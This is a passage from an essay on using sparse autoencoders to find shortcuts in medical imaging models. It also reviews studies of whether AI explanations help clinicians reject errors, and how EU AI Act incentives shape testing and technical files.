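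Subgroup tests also have limits. They require a record of which scanner made each image, and a rare group may contain too few patients to measure accuracy reliably. A drop in accuracy doesn't show its cause, and patients may differ between scanners unless researchers scan the same tissue on several machines, as in these two studies. But manufacturers have to monitor their devices after sale anyway, and an unexplained drop in one group is still a reason to investigate.

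A developer who can read the embedding but has no SAE can train a linear classifier to predict the scanner from the raw numbers. If *u* is the direction it finds, scaled to length 1, then

$$x' = x - (x \cdot u)\,u$$

removes everything along that direction. The developer can then retrain the diagnostic classifier and see whether it does better on another scanner. Witte and colleagues compared their method only with the untouched embedding, so their study can't show whether the SAE was necessary. Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that simpler baselines also detect spurious cues in language models is a reason to make that comparison.

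The SAE has a clearer advantage with shortcuts that nobody suspects. Sun and colleagues discovered that their prostate model used blur and tissue edges, and they did so without the labels that a subgroup test would have required.

### Why a clean search proves little

A search for bad features can miss a shortcut because the dictionary has no feature for it. Kim and colleagues' SAE explains just over 80% of the variation in Virchow2's embeddings, and a shortcut could lie in the rest. Predictions from the reconstructed embeddings were very close on average to those from the original embeddings, but an average, like a high R², can hide a rare shortcut.

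The dictionary may also contain a feature for a shortcut that nobody has recognised. Only about 10,000 of Kim and colleagues' features were active on more than one patch in a thousand, and a feature for a rare artefact could be among the other 30,000. ProtoMIL avoids much of this problem because its classifier can use only the features that people reviewed. However, the pathologist judged that only 75% of the features active on lymph nodes responded to a single pathological pattern, so some of the others might respond to an artefact as well as real tissue.

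The scanner's effect can also be spread across many features. If 40 features each respond slightly to the scanner and add 0.05 to the score, together they add 2, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 88%. None of them would stand out in a list of the top ten features, and removing any one would barely change the output.

The search results also depend on the images used. If every cancer in the collection came from one scanner, a feature for that scanner could be mistaken for a tumour feature, and more slides from the same collection wouldn't reveal the mistake. The chest-drain feature could be mistaken for an effusion feature in much the same way.

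Some weaknesses may appear only when slides are altered, so a search that uses only ordinary slides could easily miss them. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes image changes that researchers optimised to distort the embeddings of UNI2-h. The same changes also reduced the performance of six other pathology models, whose weights the researchers hadn't used. According to Zafeiriou and colleagues, Patra and colleagues (2026) identified mechanisms associated with such weaknesses by combining SAEs with activation patching, which replaces activations from one run of a model with those from another.

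How much a clean result should reassure a developer depends on how often the search finds shortcuts that exist. Suppose 30% of similar models rely on a serious shortcut and the search never raises a false alarm. If it finds 60% of real shortcuts, a clean result lowers the probability of a shortcut from 30% to about 15%:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7} \approx 0.15$$

If the search finds only 10% of shortcuts, the probability is still about 28%. None of these studies measures the share of shortcuts that a search finds. Developers could estimate it by planting many kinds of shortcut in training data, as Kim and colleagues did with folds, and giving the resulting models to reviewers who don't know what to look for.

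## Whether explanations help clinicians decide

If developers miss a shortcut in a model before a hospital uses it, the clinician may be the last person able to catch the errors it causes. Zafeiriou and colleagues offer pathologists maps and feature removal partly to help them catch such errors. Researchers have studied whether explanations make clinicians better at catching errors, using heat maps, named signs of disease and written reasoning.

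### Trust, agreement, accuracy and error rejection

Studies of explanations measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Stated trust is the trust clinicians report on a questionnaire. Agreement is the share of cases where their final decision matches the AI's output. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right, and error rejection is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that clinicians overrule. Of the four, error rejection is closest to human oversight as the AI Act describes it.

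An explanation can improve the first three and worsen the last. In a hypothetical example, software labels 100 mammograms as "cancer" or "no cancer" and gets 80 right. There are only two labels, so a radiologist who rejects a wrong label chooses the right one.

| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Right labels accepted | 72 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
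| Wrong labels rejected | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Agreement | 80 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 84 of 100 | 86 of 100 |

The radiologist trusts the software more, agrees with it more often and makes two more correct decisions, but she now misses 13 of its 20 errors instead of eight. Her accuracy is

$$A = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

where *p* is the share of the software's labels that are right, *a* the share of right labels she accepts, and *r* the share of wrong labels she rejects. The explanations raise *a* from 0.90 to 0.99 and lower *r* from 0.60 to 0.35. With these numbers, they improve her accuracy only if the software is right more than about 74% of the time. If a new scanner reduces *p* to 0.6 and her habits stay the same, she will be right on 78% of scans without explanations and 73% with them. A study at a hospital where the software works well could therefore find a benefit that becomes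 a harm elsewhere.

### Heat maps and a biased model

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023) deliberately showed clinicians faulty models. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps on the patient's chest X-ray.

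The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were about 73% accurate without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat-map explanations and by 4.4 with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

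This result is discouraging for the use of explanations as a safeguard, because the evidence of the shortcut was on the screen. A developer who saw a pneumonia model responding to bone density would look for a fault, but a clinician has to interpret the highlighted area while also diagnosing the patient.

SAEs might do better here, because the words "low bone density" beside a pneumonia rating would probably be harder to overlook than a coloured patch over a bone. But the dictionary would need to have such a feature, and the feature would need the right name. A language model naming it from radiologists' reports might label it "pneumonia in an elderly patient" instead, which would make the biased prediction look sensible.

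Heat maps may add little even when nobody has tampered with the model. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of its sample, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, a survey, 97 clinicians reported high trust in heat maps. This is evidence about stated trust but not about the other three outcomes.

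Some researchers had already concluded that explanation methods should not be compulsory. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, describe failures of these methods that can cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorously validating the model, on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* adds that requiring an explanation of an opaque model currently means using methods that explain it after the fact.

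That objection applies to an SAE if the software only lists its features beside the output. It applies less to the Gleason grading system, which computes the grade from the features themselves. The case for validation is strong because validation measures *p*, and the mammography example shows how much depends on *p*. But an explanation might help a radiologist identify which of today's scans the model got wrong, which validation can't do. That is a good reason to keep testing explanations even if regulators don't require them.

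### Named signs of melanoma

Dermatologists have tried explanations that resemble a list of named features. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, begin with the problem that heat maps are ambiguous. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious structure in the highlighted part of a mole will assume that the AI used it, but the AI may have used a ruler or a pen mark in the same area. This is a form of confirmation bias, and more expertise may not prevent it, because experts are good at finding suspicious structures.

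Chanda and colleagues' system names the signs of melanoma it has detected and shows where they are. Dermatologists reported more confidence in their own diagnoses and more trust in the system than when they used one without explanations. Naming a sign makes clear what the system detected in a highlighted area, but the dermatologist still can't tell whether the system's diagnosis depended on that sign. The researchers also mention an earlier large study in which participants mostly ignored explanations for skin images.

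Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) measured decisions in a follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each of melanomas and harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis, and later with the diagnosis, the named signs and their locations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they got right, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

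The average gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant (P = 0.013) but amounted to about half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse.

The order of the two rounds weakens the result. Every dermatologist saw the explanations on a second look at the same images, and a second look could improve a diagnosis by itself. A control group that saw the AI without explanations both times would have shown how much. The overall score also combines cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong, so it doesn't show whether the dermatologists rejected more of the AI's errors.

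Eye tracking showed that dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI and when the lesion was complex. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as greater mental effort. The dermatologists were evidently not accepting every diagnosis without thought, but eye tracking does not measure whether their decisions were correct.

The study shows that a model can give named explanations without becoming much less accurate. On images from the same sources as the training data, the explainable classifier's balanced accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary classifier. On images from other sources, their scores were 76.9% and 77.1%, respectively.

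### Written reasoning in radiology

The largest recent gain comes from a study of language models, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. They worked without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

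The ranges in the table cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was medically correct and cases where it was not. For the five diagnoses, "right" and "followed" refer to the one at the top of the list.

| GPT-4's answer | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
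| Five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them spot and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with only a diagnosis, so catching errors probably doesn't explain the 7.2-point advantage.

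One possible source of the step-by-step format's advantage is GPT-4 itself, which was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it didn't. Another is that radiologists accepted its right answers more often when they saw that format. A regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct still favoured the step-by-step format. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the format had no significant effect. This doesn't rule out a real benefit, because the percentages they report for this subset are consistent with only eight cases, and the radiologists with AI got 90% to 96% of them right, which left little room for improvement.

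The radiologists' response to bad explanations is more worrying. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step reasoning contained an error, they followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. The numbers are small, but they show no sign that radiologists treated flaws in the reasoning as a warning. An unfaithful explanation would be even harder to notice, because every statement in it can be medically correct.

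Two other findings show why the four outcomes should be measured separately. Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed, so a questionnaire would have missed the effect. Spitzer and colleagues also report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. When the AI is more accurate than the reader, agreeing with it more often raises accuracy, even if the reader checks nothing.

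### When the advice is always right

A favourable result can also depend on the choice of cases. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped clinicians, but the study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. With *p* equal to 1, the formula above reduces to *A* = *a*, so accuracy equals agreement with the AI. Any explanation that persuaded clinicians to follow the advice would therefore have scored well. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could impair clinicians' performance and recommends testing this.

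Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions pushed radiologists towards the wrong reading of mammograms, however experienced they were. The radiologist in the invented mammography case would face the same pressure from the score before the software gave her any reasons for it.

### From judging features to using them

Studies of medical SAEs have not yet had clinicians diagnose patients with the features in view. Instead, a radiologist edited reports from SAE-Rad, pathologists judged whether images from *SCALE* looked plausible, and medical experts predicted when a search engine's features would be active. Zafeiriou and colleagues propose a reader study in which pathologists would see the features while making a diagnosis.

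The dermatology results are the best guide to what such a study might find, but SAE features differ from that system's skin signs in ways that could matter. Dermatologists annotated the signs used to train the skin classifier, much as pathologists' outlines shaped the Gleason features, but a language model names many other SAE features afterwards. The experiments on heat maps, skin signs and written reasoning also had no equivalent of feature removal, which would let a pathologist test a suspicion herself. This might make her better at catching errors, or it might reassure her about a grade that is wrong for another reason.

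### A trial with planted errors

A trial could answer these questions by having pathologists grade slides under four conditions: no AI, the AI's grade alone, the grade with a faithful explanation, and the grade with a plausible but unfaithful one. Some of the AI's grades would be wrong, and the pathologists would know that the AI makes mistakes but not on which slides. The slides would come from archives, so the trial would not affect any patient's care.

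Zafeiriou and colleagues' system could supply both faithful and unfaithful explanations. For each slide, the researchers would remove the features for each named structure in turn and record the change in the grade. The faithful explanation would show the structure whose removal changed the grade most, and the unfaithful one would show a structure that is on the slide but whose removal barely changed the grade. Both would describe the tissue correctly and in the same format, so the pathologist couldn't tell which was faithful by looking at the slide. The researchers would have to leave out slides on which no named structure affects the grade, which would exclude some of pattern 4.

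*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* is a partial precedent for the proposed trial. In 10 cases, clinicians chose an insulin dose unaided, then after seeing the AI's dose, and then after seeing that dose with an explanation that the researchers had secretly scrambled. Experts checked the scrambled explanations to ensure none matched a rare but plausible situation. This tests whether clinicians accept nonsensical explanations. The proposed trial would use explanations that make medical sense, since these are the ones clinicians are likely to believe.

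Each comparison would answer a different question.

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| AI alone and no AI | How much does the grade help when it is right, and mislead when it is wrong? |
| Faithful explanation and AI alone | Does knowing what the model used improve decisions? |
| Unfaithful explanation and AI alone | Does a believable but false reason make errors harder to reject? |
| Faithful and unfaithful explanations | Do pathologists benefit from what the explanation reports, or just from having one? |

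If both explanations raised pathologists' trust in the model and agreement with it by the same amount, but did not change how often pathologists rejected its errors, the explanations would work as persuasion whether or not they were faithful. If pathologists rejected more errors with the faithful explanation, the same features could both explain the model's output and help pathologists check it.

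The planted errors should be of two kinds. In the first, the model gives the wrong grade because it relies on a shortcut, such as a tissue fold that it has learned to associate with cancer. A faithful explanation would include the fold, so researchers would need to name artefact features as well as gland features. In the second, the grade is wrong for a reason that the explanation can't show, such as a fault in the rule that turns the patterns into a final grade. If faithful explanations help pathologists reject only the first kind of error, the benefit comes from the explanations' content. If they help equally with both, they may only be making pathologists more cautious, which a printed warning could do more simply.

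To avoid the second-look problem in the melanoma study, each pathologist should see each slide once, with the conditions rotated so that every slide appears under all four across the group. With rotation, though, a pathologist who sees a fold named on one slide may start looking for folds on the others. Assigning each pathologist to a single condition would prevent this but would require more pathologists.

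Measuring error rejection also takes more data than measuring accuracy, because only the wrong outputs count. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in error rejection from 60% to 50%, the trial would need about 385 judgements of wrong grades under each condition that uses AI. If each pathologist read 15 slides per condition, five of them with wrong grades, that would take 77 pathologists. The true number would be higher, because judgements by the same person or of the same slide are not independent. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, the 23 radiologists who were shown step-by-step reasoning made only 92 judgements of wrong diagnoses.

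An error rate of one in three is much higher than a hospital would tolerate. Pathologists who noticed it would become suspicious and would probably reject more of the software's errors in the trial than in routine work, where the software might be right for days at a time. The researchers could repeat the main comparison with errors on one slide in 20 to see whether any advantage for faithful explanations remains when pathologists have little reason to expect a mistake.

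## Whether regulation draws the method from checking models to giving reasons

Manufacturers can sell an imaging device without running a trial like this, and the law and their own interests will influence what they test instead. Legal demands for explainability may lead researchers and manufacturers to write reasons for clinicians and neglect to test what the model computes. This worry combines three claims: that the law requires a reason for each output, that researchers believe it does and design their systems accordingly, and that manufacturers gain more from a readable explanation than from an internal check. Each claim could be true without the others and needs different evidence.

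### What the law requires

The claim about the law would be right if some provision required makers of imaging devices to give a reason for each result. Article 86 of the AI Act creates such a duty but doesn't cover imaging software, and Articles 11, 13 and 14 do not clearly require a reason for each case. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) read the rules in much the same way in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Regulators set an outcome, such as deployers being able to interpret the output, and leave the method open.

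Technical standards could change this, and their wording could matter more in practice than the wording of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still writing the standards for the Act. Günther and colleagues point out that a manufacturer that follows these standards will be presumed to comply with the Act once the EU has published their references in its Official Journal. If a standard required only explanations that users find clear, a list of feature names might be enough. If it also required evidence that the explanations are faithful, the manufacturer would have to test the model.

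### What researchers believe

Some researchers overstate what the law requires. Orgad and colleagues write that the AI Act "mandates explainability for high-risk AI systems", and cite a page on Article 86, which excludes most medical devices. Sovrano and colleagues write that new laws implicitly require explanation methods. Lan and colleagues give €35 million or 7% of turnover as the penalty for breaching the Act's transparency duties, although that ceiling applies only to prohibited practices.

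These three papers show what some researchers believe, but none trains an SAE on a medical model. To show that the belief affects study designs, someone would have to interview researchers or compare many studies. Suppose 60% of the papers that don't mention the law test whether the model relies on its features, compared with 40% of those that do. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 95 papers in each group.

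Of the seven medical studies compared earlier, only the Gleason grading study by Zafeiriou and colleagues names a law in its main text, and it also has the most thorough removal test. This is the opposite of what we would expect if regulation drew the method away from checking models, though one study can't establish a trend.

Automated naming of SAE features also did not originate with the AI Act. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe features in 2023, before the Act became law, and their models had no clinical users. Medical researchers adopted automated naming along with the rest of the method. The law may still encourage them to stop their analysis once the features have names.

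### What manufacturers gain

The best evidence about manufacturers would be their regulatory filings, products and promises to hospitals. PathAI, which develops AI for pathology, has published research on SAEs. On its website, Le and colleagues present interpretability as a way to build decision-makers' trust, debug silent failures and shortcut learning, and reduce the risk of catastrophic failure in real use. All but the first are reasons to check the model. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, also on the company's website, presents SAEs as a promising way to extract monosemantic features. But these research publications don't show what PathAI tells regulators or puts in its products.

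Regulatory filings would be more informative. European technical files are normally confidential, but the FDA publishes summaries of many of the devices it clears. It is unclear whether any mention an SAE. Even a complete search could mislead. A company that used an SAE only during development might leave it out of the public summary, while a list of features shown to radiologists would probably be included. Public documents would therefore tend to overstate how often manufacturers use the method to give reasons rather than to check models.

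Manufacturers don't seem to need a readable explanation to get a device onto the American market. According to Lan and colleagues, a recent FDA document acknowledges that authorised devices often offer only limited explainability. Any advantage from providing explanations would have to come from hospitals that prefer to buy devices with them.

### Why a readable explanation may pay better

Once features have names, showing them takes almost no work. A removal test takes more, because someone has to choose the features, find suitable controls and repeat the test after every update. The names also make a better demonstration for a hospital than a table of removal test results.

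A manufacturer that tests only whether clinicians can follow an explanation may approve an unfaithful one. Orgad and colleagues treat understandability and faithfulness as independent, so a high score on one is not evidence of the other. Lan and colleagues warn auditors about studies that rely mainly on people's subjective ratings and studies that show convincing pictures without randomised controls. A picture can look right even if it would look the same for a model with random weights.

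The legal consequences of finding a shortcut may matter more than cost or presentation. A company that finds that its model depends on the scanner has to fix the problem or disclose it. In an invented example, 30% of similar models have a serious shortcut, and a check that costs €50,000 always finds it. Fixing the model costs €2 million in retraining, validation and delay. A company that checks can expect to spend €50,000 + 0.3 × €2 million = €650,000.

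A company that doesn't check pays only if someone else discovers the shortcut after sale, when the recall and damages cost €10 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the company's expected cost is 0.3 × 0.1 × €10 million, or €300,000, so it saves money by not checking. If the chance is 40%, the expected cost is €1.2 million and checking is cheaper. The two costs are equal when the chance is about 22%. The calculation leaves out the harm to patients whose cancers the model misses, which costs the company nothing unless someone traces it to the model. Regulators could change the result by comparing how devices perform across scanners after sale, or by making the check compulsory.

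### Why the law may reward internal checks

The AI Act also requires manufacturers to manage risks (Article 9) and make their systems accurate and robust (Article 15). These duties require a manufacturer to address a foreseeable scanner effect even if no clinician asks for a reason. An SAE might help the manufacturer find the cause.

Sovrano and colleagues' reading of the Act supports this. They call faithfulness and robustness the "non-negotiable baseline" for every duty they examined, while the need for brevity depends on the audience. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must be brief but need not be detailed, while the reverse holds for the technical documentation. They suggest that manufacturers show simple rules on the screen and keep fuller diagnostics in the technical file, so that any simplification is a deliberate choice that someone can review.

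Zafeiriou and colleagues responded to the Act's language on transparency and oversight in a similar way, giving the pathologist maps and supporting them with a removal test. But no article clearly obliges a manufacturer to do this. The documentation duties will reward internal checks only if notified bodies ask how the manufacturer knows that its explanation is faithful. If they accept a fluent description of the features, manufacturers will still be drawn to that easier option. The law therefore allows both uses of the method, and the stronger pull toward readable explanations probably comes from the incentives surrounding the law.

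### Other reasons for the same pattern

Researchers may simply do what their data allow. Chest X-ray collections often pair each image with a radiologist's report, so a language model can name thousands of features without new work by doctors. Zafeiriou and colleagues had prostate datasets with outlines from several pathologists and biopsies scanned on three machines, so they could test the feature names against those outlines and the grades across scanners. The annotations still limited what they could name. They left out three structures, for each of which at least two pathologists had agreed on no more than 1,362 squares of tissue, compared with at least 3,956 for each structure they kept.

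This explanation fits studies of both kinds. Witte and colleagues, who don't mention the law, looked for scanner features in a collection where the same tissue had been scanned on two scanners. If data are the main constraint, publishing more paired scans would probably lead to more internal checks than another legal duty would.

Academic rewards may also discourage researchers from checking models. Orgad and colleagues write that interpretability papers can succeed on a new method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as engineering. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on practical uses of interpretability, 21.8% had at least one reviewer who judged them not actionable enough. This evidence concerns machine-learning research in general, and medical imaging journals may differ.

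Researchers also rarely know the right answer about a model's internals. They can score a generated report against a radiologist's report, but they have no list of the features that a pathology model should use. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A later study found that both were partly right, but their methods had made the results impossible to compare. If specialists can disagree this much about a network built for research, a manufacturer has reason to prefer a test with a clear score.

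Researchers can get around the problem by building models whose mechanisms they know. Lan and colleagues mention InterpBench, a collection of 86 small networks of this kind for testing whether a method recovers the known mechanisms. The planted tissue folds in Kim and colleagues' study are a medical equivalent, though with only one shortcut.

The AI Act's staggered dates will make it possible to separate the law's effect from these other causes. From December 2027, patients should be able to use Article 86 against some emergency-triage tools but not against imaging devices. If the law leads developers to give reasons, explanations for individual cases should become more common in triage tools, with less change in imaging. If data or academic rewards are responsible, there is no obvious reason for the two groups to diverge at that date. Triage tools are easier to explain because they use fewer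 variables, so the comparison should be of changes in each group, not starting levels.

### Explanation cards for doctors

Günther and colleagues' explanation cards, first proposed in June 2026, would make the provider state which conclusions an explanation supports. Besides their card for loan applicants, they designed one for a doctor whose software predicts chronic heart disease and explains its predictions with SHAP. SHAP writes a prediction as a sum:

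$$f(x) = \Phi_1(x) + \dots + \Phi_d(x) + \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the contribution of variable *j*, and the last term is the average prediction. In the example, age contributes −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for her patient if he were ten years older.

That conclusion can be wrong because each contribution may depend on all the variables. Suppose making the patient ten years older raises the contribution of age by 0.22 but lowers the contribution of chest pain during exercise by 0.30. If the other contributions stay the same, the predicted risk falls by 0.08, even though a plot of the age contributions slopes upward.

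To prepare the card, the software finds the 50 most similar patients and plots their SHAP values for age. It then changes each patient's age, keeps everything else fixed, and records the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the two differ widely, the card shows that the plot doesn't reflect how the prediction changes with age. The provider has to run this test, but the doctor doesn't need to know the mathematics of SHAP.

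The manufacturer of the Gleason system could state on a card that the cribriform map shows only part of the evidence for pattern 4, that the comedonecrosis map varies between training runs, and that agreement with pathologists is lower on Hamamatsu scans. It would need removal, stability and scanner tests to support those statements, so the explanation for the pathologist would depend on checks of the model.

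Adapting the cards from tabular data to SAEs would require changing what they report as well as their wording. Günther and colleagues prove that if each SHAP value depends little on the other variables (an unexplained variance of at most ε), a sum of separate one-variable effects approximates the model with a mean squared error of at most *d*²ε, where *d* is the number of variables. With 10 variables and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 0.01, which means a typical error of at most 0.1. With 2,048 SAE features and the same ε, the limit is about 419, which is useless for a probability. A card for an SAE would therefore be more useful if it reported the measured effects of removing features. Günther and colleagues leave the question of whether the cards prevent misunderstandings to future user studies.

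### Auditing the research behind an explanation

A card is only as good as the tests behind it. Lan and colleagues, also writing in June 2026, want researchers to develop common guidelines for auditing those tests. They propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit into a paper. The platform would link each claim to its evidence, so that readers following a claim would get a warning if an assumption turned out to be false. They cite reporting standards for gene-activity experiments as a precedent.

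The guidelines for SAEs include checking whether a feature misses cases it should cover, comparing results with random models, intervening on features, and training with several seeds. A hypothetical audit shows why the details matter. Researchers claim to have found the parts of a language model that detect signs of a heart attack in short patient descriptions. The auditors confirm the code, the data and the main results, but find that the researchers measured only the probability of the answer "urgent" and never compared it with the probability of "non-urgent".

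Suppose restoring one part of the model raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.20 to 0.30 and that of "non-urgent" from 0.20 to 0.45, with other words making up the rest. By the researchers' measure, this part supports the urgent answer. But the log of the ratio of "urgent" to "non-urgent" falls from 0 to about −0.4, so the part pushes the decision toward "non-urgent". The auditors therefore reject the study's central claim.

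This mistake can't occur in a classifier with only two possible answers, because one probability rises exactly when the other falls. Auditors of imaging devices would need their own guidelines, and some of the advice for language models wouldn't apply. Lan and colleagues say that nobody should rely on an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it, and that passing one audit doesn't make a study sound. A public platform couldn't examine a confidential technical file, though a notified body could use the platform's guidelines to decide what to ask for.

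### Judging interpretability by what people do with it

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad and colleagues propose judging research by the decisions it supports. They call a result actionable if it informs a decision outside interpretability that people would not otherwise have made, and they rate it on how precisely it specifies the action and how well someone has tested that action. (Fazl Barez is an author of both this paper and the auditing proposal, so the two are not entirely independent.)

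Bouzid and colleagues' attempt to stop MAIRA-2 from inventing phone calls has a precise goal but fails this standard. Removing the formal-language feature from MedGemma does better because it makes the answers more consistent, but a hospital could get most of that benefit by rewriting the questions. Orgad and colleagues ask for this kind of comparison with simpler methods.

The standard is less reliable for explanations aimed at clinicians. One of its measures is whether people perform better with an explanation. If a model is usually right, an unfaithful explanation could pass by making radiologists more likely to accept its answers. Orgad and colleagues list faithfulness only among the measures for people who change the model. A clinical version should also require faithfulness in explanations for clinicians and measure how often clinicians reject wrong outputs.

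Their proposal does connect the two groups in another way, by suggesting that clinicians' complaints about unreliable explanations could reveal faults to engineers. If several pathologists reported that the map and the grade disagreed on slides from one hospital, the manufacturer would know where to begin its removal tests. A readable explanation could then help verify the model, if someone collected the complaints and had access to the model.

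Orgad and colleagues identify a harder problem for regulators, which is whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. They consider this "currently largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public. Removing a feature can show that a model uses it, but failing to find a shortcut can't show that none exists.

### A technical file for a Gleason grading device

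The table shows what a manufacturer that wants to sell a device like Zafeiriou and colleagues' grading system could write about the SAE in its technical file. The thresholds are invented, and the manufacturer should set its own before seeing the results. The last column describes a hypothetical company that only shows a named map beside each grade and asks pathologists whether the map looks right and is easy to follow.

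| Claim | Test | Control | Fails if | Intended reader | Left empty by a purely user-facing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The SAE fits images from every supported scanner | Measure reconstruction error on each scanner | Slides from the training hospital | Median error is above 0.30 | Notified body | All entries |
| "Cribriform" features respond to cribriform glands | Compare the map with labels from another hospital | Pattern 4 tissue without these glands | The 95% interval for the AUROC extends below 0.70 | Notified body; pathologist | Control and threshold |
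| The maps survive retraining | Train and name the features seven times | Repeated naming from the same SAE | Any map's AUROC varies by more than 0.05 | Notified body | All entries |
| The grade relies on the named features | Remove each pattern's named features | Unnamed features matched in number, frequency and strength | Less than half of the pattern's calls disappear, or a random set removes as many | Notified body; pathologist, through a card | All entries |
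| The grade does not depend on the scanner | Scan the same biopsies on every supported machine | Repeat scans on one machine | Weighted kappa between two machines' grades is below 0.80 | Notified body; hospital | All entries |
| Folds and ink do not change the grade | Add them to clean slides | Harmless edits of the same size | More than 1% of grades change | Notified body; hospital | All entries |
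| The maps help pathologists reject wrong grades | Run a reader study with planted errors | The grade without a map | Pathologists reject no more errors with the map | Notified body; hospital | Test, control and threshold |

Zafeiriou and colleagues' results show how such a file might turn out. The system passes the fit test, since the SAE's median reconstruction error was between 0.16 and 0.27 on every dataset and scanner. But it fails the scanner test, because on 323 biopsies the grades from Leica scans agreed with those from Grundium scans at a kappa of 0.872 and with those from Hamamatsu scans at only 0.741. The system couldn't score another 16 biopsies on all three scanners, because the software had divided the Hamamatsu scans into fragments that were too small. This failure wouldn't appear in a file that reported only the scored biopsies.

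The cribriform map fails until the manufacturer has more data. Its AUROC on pattern 4 tissue from another hospital was 0.789, which looks adequate, but the whole test set came from only 21 patients and the 95% interval runs from 0.629 to 0.963. The comedonecrosis map fails the retraining test, and the other five pass.

Patterns 3 and 5 clearly pass the removal test on the size of the drop. For pattern 4, slightly more than half of the calls disappeared on the subset of 100 slides but slightly less than half on all 506. The result therefore depends on which slides the manufacturer counts, which is a good reason to name the test slides in advance. The control is incomplete for all three patterns because the random features did not match the named ones in strength. The published evaluation has no results for added folds and ink or for a reader study.

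The failed entries would still be useful. The manufacturer could remove the Hamamatsu scanner from the list of supported machines, hide the comedonecrosis map, and tell pathologists that the maps explain only part of a pattern 4 grade. A company with only the user-facing explanation would have no basis for these decisions.

The table has no row for the claim that the model is free of shortcuts, because no available test could support that claim. In the file, the manufacturer can list the shortcuts it looked for and the results, but it should not describe that list as complete.

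Someone outside the company would also need to be able to repeat the tests. Zafeiriou and colleagues do not share their trained models, because the licence for the foundation model UNI2-h restricts the distribution of anything derived from it. The licence also excludes commercial use, so a manufacturer would need separate permission to build a product on UNI2-h. That permission would have to let a notified body run the trained models as well as read the technical file.
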